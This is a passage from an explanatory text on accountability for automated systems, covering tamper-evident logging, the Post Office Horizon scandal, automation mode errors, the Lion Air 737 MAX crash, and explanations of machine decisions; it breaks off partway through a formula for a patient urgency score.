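| 7 | Pump delivers 10 mL/h | b35a | **0ab6** |
| 8 | Patient's breathing rate falls below the alarm limit | 92ce | **61af** |

To verify the log, an investigator starts at row 1 and recalculates each hash. The first three match. At row 4 she hashes 03f8 joined to the edited text and gets 4d19, but the log holds e6b2, so verification fails there. It also fails at every later row, because she carries the new value forward.

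The forger could replace e6b2 with 4d19. Row 4 would then pass, but row 5 would fail because its stored hash was calculated from e6b2. Repairing row 5 moves the failure to row 6, and so on. A forger who can rewrite the whole log will continue to the end and store the entire right-hand column, which is a valid chain. The only trace left is that the last hash is now 61af instead of 92ce, which reveals the change only if someone beyond the forger's reach kept a copy of 92ce. Deleting row 8, the last row, is even easier. It leaves a valid chain that ends at b35a and contains no sign that the patient came to harm.

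At almost no cost, the hospital could send its latest hash to a regulator every hour without revealing anything about any patient. Each hash protects only the rows recorded before it was sent, so someone at the hospital could still rewrite the rows from 09:14 without detection until the 10:00 hash was sent.

### Signatures and changing keys

A *digital signature* ties a hash to whoever holds a particular key. The signer uses a secret private key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. Signing 92ce covers all eight rows. An outsider could still recalculate the chain but could not sign the resulting hash, 61af.

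Whoever holds the key can sign a forged chain as easily as the true one. If the hospital keeps both the log and the key, its signature protects the log from tampering by others but not by the hospital itself. Like a shared login, a signature also doesn't show who was using the key.

Keys can also be stolen. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a log that must stay on a machine an attacker may one day capture. They wanted to ensure that the attacker could not read entries made before the capture, or alter or destroy them without detection. Their solution is to change the key after every entry. The machine and a trusted server start with the same key. The machine uses it to calculate an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the key to produce the next one, and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds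 the key for entry 501 but cannot reverse the hash function to recover the earlier keys. The server can regenerate all the keys from the first and check every code.

If the pump worked this way, a technician who broke into its software at noon could not change its 09:14 record undetected, though he could make it record anything from noon onwards. The scheme also depends on the server keeping the first secret safe, because anyone who has that secret can forge the whole log.

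### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the assumption that the keeper of the log is honest. In their design, auditors repeatedly challenge the keeper to prove that individual events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. A plain hash chain can support both proofs, but slowly, because the auditor has to work through every row in between.

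They used a form of *Merkle tree*, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. For the pump's log, the computer hashes each of the eight rows, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, leaving four hashes. It repeats the step to get two, and then one, called the *root*. The hospital gives the root to the auditor.

To prove later that row 4 belongs to the log, the hospital sends the auditor the row itself and three hashes: the hash of row 3, the combined hash of rows 1 and 2, and the combined hash of rows 5 to 8. The auditor then takes these steps:

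1. Hash row 4.
2. Join the result to the hash of row 3 and hash again, which gives the combined hash of rows 3 and 4.
3. Join that to the combined hash of rows 1 and 2 and hash again, which covers rows 1 to 4.
4. Join that to the combined hash of rows 5 to 8 and hash once more.

If the result equals the root, row 4 was in the log with exactly that wording. The auditor has not read any other row, which matters when the other rows concern other patients. (Short entries need some care. An outsider could guess that row 3 reads "Nurse types 5" and confirm it by hashing the guess, so designers often add a random value to each row.)

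Proving that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, because each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach reported that their system could handle more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, far more than a hospital ward would need. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a public scheme for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on the same kind of tree.

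Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest keeper could maintain two logs and give the root of one to the hospital's insurer and the root of the other to the nurse's lawyer. Each log would pass its own checks, so the insurer and the lawyer would discover the fraud only by comparing their roots.

All these methods protect an entry only after the log has accepted it. A false entry, like the dose reading at Tyler, would stay false. A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the vendor never sent the row about its update, the other seven rows would still form a valid chain. A failed verification doesn't show what the original entry was or who changed it, and a faulty disk can break a chain just as tampering can. The hospital would need a separate backup to restore the original row.

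### Horizon's false shortfalls

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed *subpostmasters* ran most branches. They compared their cash and stock with the amounts Horizon calculated, and the Post Office demanded that they make up any shortfall. It also brought many of the resulting prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim of the theft was also the investigator and prosecutor. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted over the years the later public inquiry examined, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the number imprisoned at 236.

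Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a subpostmistress recorded the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch that she also served. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four receipts of £8,000. Its records now showed £32,000 received, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Nobody had tampered with the records, so a hash chain would have preserved all four receipts without revealing the error.

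A group of 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to court. The High Court gave its judgment on Horizon itself, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), on 16 December 2019. The court had to consider whether the system was "robust", how accurate its data were, and whether its bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*). It found numerous problems and ruled for the subpostmasters, as their own barristers reported (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*). The judge, Peter Fraser, concluded that bugs had produced false shortfalls on many occasions.

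### Remote access and the audit data

The parties also disputed *remote access*, which counsel defined at the trial as "injecting, editing or deleting accounting data in branch accounts", according to the official transcript, Opus 2 International's *Alan Bates & Others v Post Office Limited* (2019). The Post Office had wrongly maintained for years that nobody could do this. Fujitsu's support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, they could do so through the branch's own counter, which made the entry look like the subpostmaster's work. Some staff used privileged accounts, and for years the log of those accounts recorded when someone had logged in and out but not what they had changed.

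This undermines a premise of the prosecutions, that only people in the branch could have affected its accounts. It does not prove that anyone at Fujitsu altered a particular defendant's figures.

Better cryptography would have solved part of this problem. If each branch had printed its latest hash every night, a subpostmaster could have shown that someone had later edited or deleted an old transaction. An inserted transaction is harder to catch, because it is added to the chain like any other new entry. To detect one, the branch would have had to sign its own transactions with a key that Fujitsu could not use. That would have been hard to guarantee, because Fujitsu wrote the software that would have held the key.

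Horizon's archive had a seal of this general kind. According to Fujitsu's standard witness statements, the system calculated a checksum for each audit file when storing it and again when someone retrieved it. At best, this showed that the file had not changed in the archive. It did not show that the transactions in the file had taken place or that the subpostmaster had entered them, but a court could easily mistake evidence about the seal for evidence about the accounts.

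Defendants also had trouble getting the data. A subpostmaster could look up recent transactions in the branch, but the full audit data were in Fujitsu's archive and had to be requested by the Post Office. Its contract covered a limited number of requests a year, with a charge for any more, and in many cases its investigators did not ask. Fujitsu also kept a database of known errors in Horizon, which would have told defence lawyers what to look for, but the Post Office did not disclose it to them. (A driver can be in a similar position after a crash if the manufacturer controls the car's data.)

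Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, contested the evidence at her trial in 2010. She had an expert witness, and her lawyers asked the court to stop the case because the Post Office had not given them the material they needed. The court refused, the jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, largely because the Post Office had neither investigated Horizon's reliability properly nor disclosed what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The total under that Act has reached 611, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

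### The inquiry and the police investigation

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. Williams found a "real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to the suicides of 13 people. The Independent reports that he also concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original Horizon was capable of error. In City AM's account, Fujitsu employees knew of the bugs, while Post Office officials "should have known". Both people who knew and people who should have known would meet the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, though those who knew and kept quiet are clearly more to blame than those who failed to ask.

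The inquiry has not yet said who was responsible for what. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* described a more substantial report as still to come, and none of the headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* had announced it by 1 December 2026. Several headlines reported that the police were focusing on 15 suspects. In May 2026 the police had eight million documents and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. They warned that this could slip by up to five years unless they nearly doubled the team, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

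In the older cases, the records are gone. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, telling the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. He complained that the Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal.

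### The presumption that the computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) calls for evidence on whether to change this rule.

The law used to require the reverse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact only if there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer, and if the computer had been operating properly or any fault could not have affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches.

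The presumption is rebuttable. The Ministry of Justice explains that if the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. A defendant who could examine the system might find this easy to show. For a subpostmaster, the evidence of faults was at Fujitsu, and a request for it could look speculative without some evidence of faults already in hand. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the Lords how anyone harmed by a glitch would make their case "without having proper access to the system".

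It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Misra challenged Horizon with an expert's help and still lost, mainly because disclosure was inadequate. Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. The presumption probably encouraged those pleas by making a defence look hopeless, but removing it without better disclosure would have left most defendants with much the same problem.

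### Arguments over reform

The main argument against reform is practical. Computer evidence now appears in many prosecutions, including those for fraud, rape and high-volume driving offences. The Ministry of Justice warns that if section 69 came back unchanged, it could apply to text messages, emails and social media posts as well as accounting software. A prosecutor might then have to prove that a phone was working before using a threatening message as evidence, even if the defendant did not deny sending it.

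Section 69 was a weak safeguard anyway. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's till system had been working properly, although she was not a computer expert. A Post Office manager could probably have said the same of Horizon in good faith. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are only probabilities. A face-recognition program can work exactly as designed and still pick out the wrong person, so evidence that it was "operating properly" does not establish that its match is correct.

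Supporters of reform reply that other countries manage with stricter rules. Parallel Parliament records the Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot reading out comparisons that the minister had sent him. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. This fairly answers the claim that any stricter rule would be unworkable, but it doesn't show that those rules catch faults like Horizon's, since unaltered evidence can still be wrong. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, adds that AI and deepfakes make admissibility requirements more important.

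One possible compromise is to apply stricter rules only to evidence that software *generates*, and not to evidence that a device only *captures*. The ministry would include Horizon, fraud-detection software and automated reports from hospital handsets, and would exclude messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and data extracted from phones. This line is hard to draw, because a breathalyser also calculates its result from a sensor reading. In the pump's log, "nurse types 5" is captured, but "delivers 10 mL/h" depends on the software's unit conversion, which is the central issue in the case.

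Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed two versions of reform during the passage of the Victims and Courts Bill. The first, in February 2026, would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament). The narrower second version, in March, would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have spared prosecutors from proving that every phone worked, but it would have done little for the subpostmasters who pleaded guilty, because they did not challenge the evidence.

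Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear" (Parallel Parliament). But Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the Bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). Arbuthnot had met the minister and believed that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. These rules are quicker to change than a statute and could require earlier disclosure about a system's faults, which might have helped Misra more than a new test of admissibility. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but objected that changing the rules would leave the presumption in place.

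He also asked for changes to the civil rules, because the ministry's call for evidence covered only criminal cases. The Post Office had also pursued shortfalls in the civil courts. In 2007 it won a judgment against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington who had no lawyer at the trial, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the ministry's page still showed no response in September 2026.

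## Showing the operator what the machine is doing

Nobody could tell from Horizon's four receipts at Dalmellington that the subpostmistress's screen had failed to clear. Responsibility depends partly on knowledge, so her case, like many others, depends on what the operator could see. Operators can be blamed for ignoring a display that showed the danger clearly if they had the time and training to act. If the display showed nothing, whoever designed or approved it should face harder questions than the operator. Many accidents fall between these cases because the relevant sign was there but in a form that few people would have noticed.

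### Feedback and the ironies of automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) thought the trouble was that automation worked silently, and he disputed the common complaint that industry had automated too much. Operators get little sign of how hard a machine is working while it can still handle a problem, so when it no longer can, they have to take over a situation they have not been following.

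One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. The loss would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The plane then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. The American accident investigators gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and added that he had relied too much on the autopilot. Norman counts the crew as unaware of the developing problem, although they knew about the engine and were unaware of how close the autopilot was to its limit.

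In another case, a three-engined airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew. The flight engineer noticed that the fuel level was falling in a tank he was not using and mentioned it to the captain, although he did not understand it. The captain only then noticed that the control wheel had turned to one side. Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked that he had to keep correcting more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason much earlier.

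The wheel had been turning in front of the pilots all along, so the information was technically available. When Norman later took part in an informal simulator re-enactment, the flight engineer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

Norman thinks feedback is this poor because the automation doesn't need it. A designer who has to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. His remedy is less complete. He concedes that although any competent programmer could write a warning for an autopilot that is compensating too much, nobody knew how to build one for the next, unforeseen problem, or how to keep a crew informed without nagging them. His evidence is a few cases and a thought experiment, which make it plausible that poor feedback causes accidents but cannot show that it matters more than, say,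 a pilot's loss of manual skill.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had given reasons to think that it might not in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes the emergencies. Operators then lose the skills they no longer practise, and have to take over just when the process needs unusual handling. Until then they are supposed to watch for faults, but vigilance experiments indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. They must also judge a machine that their employer installed because it does the job better than they do. And automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control, as happened over the Pacific. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

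On her account, better displays are only part of the answer, because few people will keep looking at a display that almost never changes. A company that asks someone to watch for a rare fault all night can't fairly blame a missed warning on carelessness alone.

### Mode errors

A *mode* is a machine state that determines what effect a given input has. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes the machine is in but is wrong in its actual mode. The nurse in the hypothetical pump case made a mode error when she typed 5.

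*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. Someone watching a film gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in video mode and "mute" is a television command. The remote has no light to show its mode, so users have to remember which button they pressed last.

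Airliners have many more modes. The Flight Management System, a computer that can fly most of a route by itself, offers pilots at least five ways of changing altitude, which all behave differently. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots kept track of what the system was doing. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had used the system in airline service, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and noted what the pilots did. The pilots also answered questions during quiet parts of the flight and afterwards.

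| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 immediately included disconnecting the autothrottle, which would otherwise push the power back up |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| State when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid another aircraft | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
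| Switch on a mode after entering a new target | 5 of the 6 trainees forgot at least once, as did 2 of the 14 experienced pilots |

The observer also switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The indicator then vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, though they were looking straight at it. (Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely.)

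These figures do not measure how often pilots get confused in ordinary flying, because Sarter and Woods built the flight around difficulties they already knew about from surveys and from watching pilots train. Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing a route. Several questions also tested pilots' memory more than what they could see. Some pilots objected that they could have held the throttles back by hand. This is physically possible, but Sarter and Woods doubt that someone who did not expect the throttles to move would think to do it.

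Three of the pilots who left the autothrottle connected could later explain correctly how it behaved, but they did not apply that knowledge at the time. An investigator who looked only at their training records would conclude that they knew enough not to leave it connected.

A pilot can also lose track of a mode without touching anything, because the system changes mode by itself when, for instance, it reaches a target altitude or intervenes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The effect of an input can also depend on something the pilot has not noticed. Sarter and Woods cite the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990, in which 92 people died. On their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because of that, the selection put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation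 ignores the altitude limits the crew has programmed. The pilot had no reason to expect a change of mode and so may not have looked for one. The crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

The Indian court of inquiry nevertheless gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to realise how serious the situation was and push the throttles forward in time. Both accounts can be true, because the inquiry described what would have saved the aircraft in its last seconds, while Sarter and Woods explained why the crew saw the need for it so late.

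Pilots still made mode errors with newer automation. In the full simulated A320 flights reported in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), they also seemed to intervene late, or not at all, more often.

### Three requirements for a consistent display

Designers often call for "consistent" displays, which can mean little more than matching colours. For an operator who has to act on a display, consistency should mean at least three things.

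A given state should always look the same, and states that need different responses should look different. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit window that shows either vertical speed or angle of descent, depending on the mode. Descents of 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same there, but are very different instructions. On Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, the stall warning stopped at times while the aircraft was still stalled. People can send ambiguous signals too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer got no reply to his callouts, but this did not alarm him because the captain rarely replied. Norman uses the case to show that poor feedback can cause a crash with no automation involved.

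A display should also announce a change when it happens. Removing an indicator, as the simulator did when the glideslope failed, is a poor way to do this because people find it hard to notice an absence. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) paraphrase pilots as saying, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays. By then, there may be little time left to recover.

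Finally, a display should show the machine's actual state, not just the commanded state. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean that it was shut, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. Similarly, the screen at Tyler showed the corrected prescription as "verified" while the beam kept its old settings. Sensors can fail too, so where the consequences are serious, the display should show both the command and the measurement and draw attention to any difference.

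### Testing the display of a cruise control

It is possible to check the first of these requirements systematically. Asaf Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann published a formal test for this purpose in 2002. Its core idea is that the operator must be able to tell apart any two states that call for different actions. If *c*(*q*) is the action that a task requires in state *q*, and *d*(*q*) is what the display shows in that state, then for every pair of states *q* and *q*′:

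if *c*(*q*) ≠ *c*(*q*′), then *d*(*q*) ≠ *d*(*q*′)

Two states may share a display as long as the operator should do the same thing in both.

Degani and Andre analysed an incident from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took an exit that led to a busy junction and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the junction, which happened to be empty.

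The system has five states. The task here is to slow to below 40.

| State | Cruise control | Action needed to go below 40 | What the car shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Lift foot | Switch "off" |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Lift foot | Switch "on" |
| 3 | On, 40 stored, disengaged by the brake | Lift foot | Switch "on" |
| 4 | Engaged at 40, but the driver is going faster with the accelerator | Brake or switch off | Switch "on" |
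| 5 | Engaged and holding 40 | Brake or switch off | Switch "on" |

The display fails because states 2 and 4 look the same but require different actions. A lamp that lights whenever the cruise control is engaged would fix this, because it would be dark in states 1 to 3 and lit in 4 and 5. States 4 and 5 would still look alike, but that does no harm, as the driver has to brake or switch off in both.

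The lamp passes the test only for this task. A driver who wants to know whether it is safe to press "resume" would also have to see the stored speed, because the lamp is dark both in state 2, where there is no speed to return to, and in state 3, where the car goes back to 40. The result of the test therefore depends on which tasks are listed, and a designer who forgets one may approve a display that is dangerous for it.

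A driver also has to predict what the car will do next. To check whether the driver can, Degani and Heymann run a model of the machine alongside a model of what the user believes about it, and feed both the same events. Suppose a driver believes that pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as the brake does. He presses "set" at 40, and both models are in "cruising". He then presses the accelerator, which moves the machine model to state 4 and the user model to "manual". The models now give different predictions for what will happen when he lifts his foot, so the test reports an error. The test also looks for changes that the machine can make but the user does not know about, and for changes that the user expects but the machine cannot make.

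Andre and Degani set a stricter standard, under which the driver should not have to remember anything. Without relying on memory, even someone who understood the system perfectly could not have told state 2 from state 4, so no amount of training would have helped. The driver had pressed the button himself and could fairly be expected to remember that for a minute or two, but much less so after ten miles. That expectation cannot apply at all when the machine changes state by itself.

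A more serious weakness of the test is that it checks whether two displays differ, not whether anyone would notice the difference. The control wheel in Norman's fuel-leak case would pass, because its angle did change as the fuel drained away. Finding out whether operators would notice still requires testing the display with people. The test also has a second limit, because proving that an error is possible doesn't show how likely it is. Bolton, Zheng and Kang work on this problem in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*.

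### The Boeing 737 MAX

Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. The software relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too large while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again a few seconds later if the reading was still high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

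On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side was reading about 21 degrees higher than the other one. His control column shook from take-off, warning of a stall. Speed and altitude warnings also appeared, as the cockpit display in Code7700's *case study lion air 610* shows. *KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash* (Nuralam, 2019) reports that the crew told controllers they had problems with flight control, altitude and airspeed.

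No light or message told the pilots that MCAS was operating, and their manual did not describe it. They could see and hear the trim wheels beside their seats turn as the tail moved, but these wheels also turn in normal flight. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times while the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The captain then handed over control, and the first officer did not counter the movements strongly enough.

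An "AOA DISAGREE" alert might have pointed to the cause. Boeing meant every MAX to display it when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines, including Lion Air, had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update. It did not tell the airlines or the American regulator until after the crash.

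Under the formal test, the crew needed to tell a fault in the airspeed system from a fault in the angle-of-attack sensor. Both can set off speed and altitude warnings, but only the sensor fault also sets off MCAS, and then the pilots have to switch off the electric trim. Without the alert, the two faults looked much alike, and it was reasonable to use the airspeed checklist. The alert might still not have saved the aircraft, because the pilots would not have known that a faulty sensor could force the nose down. Knowing about MCAS was not always enough either. Boeing had told airlines about it by March 2019, when the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with the same kind of fault switched off the trim but still lost control, and 157 people died.

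The missing alert also affected the maintenance record. Another crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the night before, with the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But their log entry left out the shaking control column and the use of the trim switches, so the mechanics did not find the fault and the next crew had no warning of it. The pilots could not report the "AOA DISAGREE" alert either, because it had never appeared.

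The Indonesian investigators, the KNKT, listed nine contributing factors. Five concern Boeing's design, certification and manuals: wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, the reliance on a single sensor, the acceptance of that reliance in the safety review, the lack of guidance on MCAS, and the alert that did not work. Three concern maintenance and records: a sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, an installation test with no proof that it was done properly, and the incomplete log entry. The last is the crew's difficulty managing repeated MCAS activations, multiple alerts and radio calls, which the investigators traced partly to weaknesses already noted in the pilots' training.

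The KNKT listed the contributing factors in chronological order and gave them no weights, so the count does not show that Boeing was five times as responsible as the crew. According to the extracts in World of Aviation, a contributing factor can be an event or condition as well as an action or omission. Newspapers had to judge the factors' relative importance themselves. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes Boeing as the catalyst but adds that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) gives more equal emphasis to design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The displays support Molloy's emphasis because, although the pilots handled the emergency imperfectly, Boeing had decided what they could know about it.

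### Too many alerts

One objection to better feedback is that operators already get too much of it. Norman himself complained about instruments that each sound a buzzer at a single threshold, and Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights will confuse operators more than help them. Hospital staff dismiss many drug alerts without reading them, and a driver who has been reading may need several seconds to make sense of a car's request to take over.

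The rarity of faults explains much of this. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects it every time but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights. Over 10,000 flights, crews will hear about 101 alarms, of which one is real. A crew that expects a false alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will be wrong on the one flight with a fault. The operator at Tyler was in a similar position when she pressed "P". Anyone blaming an operator for ignoring an alarm should therefore ask how often it had been false before.

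Alerts can also interfere with one another. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would react when MCAS unexpectedly pushed the nose down, but had not included the shaking control column and the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Pilots who could cope with the nose-down push alone might well be slower to react when everything happened together.

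This is a good reason not to add an alarm for every condition, but a weak reason not to show what the machine is doing. In the Lion Air crash, several warnings came from one sensor, and the missing alert was the one that would have directed attention to that sensor. Adding it would have put one more message on the screen, but might have made the others easier to understand. Designers can also hold back minor alerts during take-off and landing, rank the rest by urgency, or continuously display information, such as how hard an autopilot is working, that operators can check when they want it. Sometimes the best remedy is to change the machine. After the crashes, Boeing revised MCAS so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, and the American regulator required a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert on every MAX.

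### Logging the display itself

The shortened pump log was misleading because readers would assume that the screen had shown the unit. The data from Lion Air 610 could have misled an investigator in the same way. The flight recorder stored the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors, which differed by twice the alert's threshold. Someone who had only those readings and Boeing's intended design would have wrongly concluded that the crew had seen "AOA DISAGREE" and ignored it.

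The log should therefore list each message, symbol and sound the machine presented, where it appeared, when it began and ended, and whether the operator dismissed it or the software held it back. Duration matters because an operator may not have had time to read a message that vanished after half a second. At Yakima, this entry would have shown how long the message stayed on the screen. The log should also distinguish between a command to show something and evidence that it appeared, since a lamp may have burned out or a screen may have frozen. An investigator who recreates the screen from the software version, as with the pump, also needs to know which options were installed and has to assume that the display was working.

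Even a perfect copy of the screen does not show what the operator took in. Some researchers record where pilots look, but Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know something without looking at its indicator. A display log can be misused for the same reason. Woods and Sarter note that reviewers who already know the outcome tend to say that all the data were available and ask why nobody put them together. A complete recording makes that mistake easier because the reviewer can pause at the decisive message, which the operator saw among a dozen others.

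The log is more conclusive when it shows that a warning never appeared, because nobody can then fairly blame the operator for ignoring it. The operator may still have had other reasons to suspect a fault, such as a noise or a colleague's remark.

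## Explaining why the machine acted

An explanation accounts for why a system produced one output and not another. A log records only what happened and in what order, so the log of the invented infusion pump shows that a "check dose" alert appeared at 09:14:07, but not why.

The nurse needed an explanation of the pump's action at 09:14, while she could still cancel the infusion. An investigator may get one months later by running a tool on the pump's software. That may help establish the cause, but it doesn't show what the nurse knew. The log should therefore store any explanation the system displayed at the time, exactly as she saw it.

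### The rule that fired

Many systems act on rules that people wrote. Suppose the pump's program contains the rule "if the rate is above 4 mg/h, show 'check dose'". The explanation is then the rule and the values that triggered it: "5 mg/h is above the limit of 4 mg/h". If the screen had shown this, the nurse would have seen the unit and might well have stopped.

In a dispute, a rule trace of this kind can prove that the program followed its instructions, given the values it held, and anyone with the source code can check this. The trace cannot prove that the values were right. At Tyler, a program correctly applying a rule that compared the measured dose with the prescription would still have reported an underdose, because the measurement was wrong. A trace also cannot show that the rule was sensible, or why nobody wrote another rule to make the pump display its unit.

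The trace also has to identify a single condition, which "dose input 2" at Tyler did not.

### The inputs that weighed most

A learned model's behaviour comes from data, so there may be no written rule to cite. Explanations of such models often list the inputs that contributed most to the output, a method known as *feature attribution*.

Take another invented case, in which a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients with suspected heart trouble. From past patients, the model has learned to calculate an urgency score:

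*s* = 20 + 0.5 × (*h* − 70) + 10*a* + 25*c*

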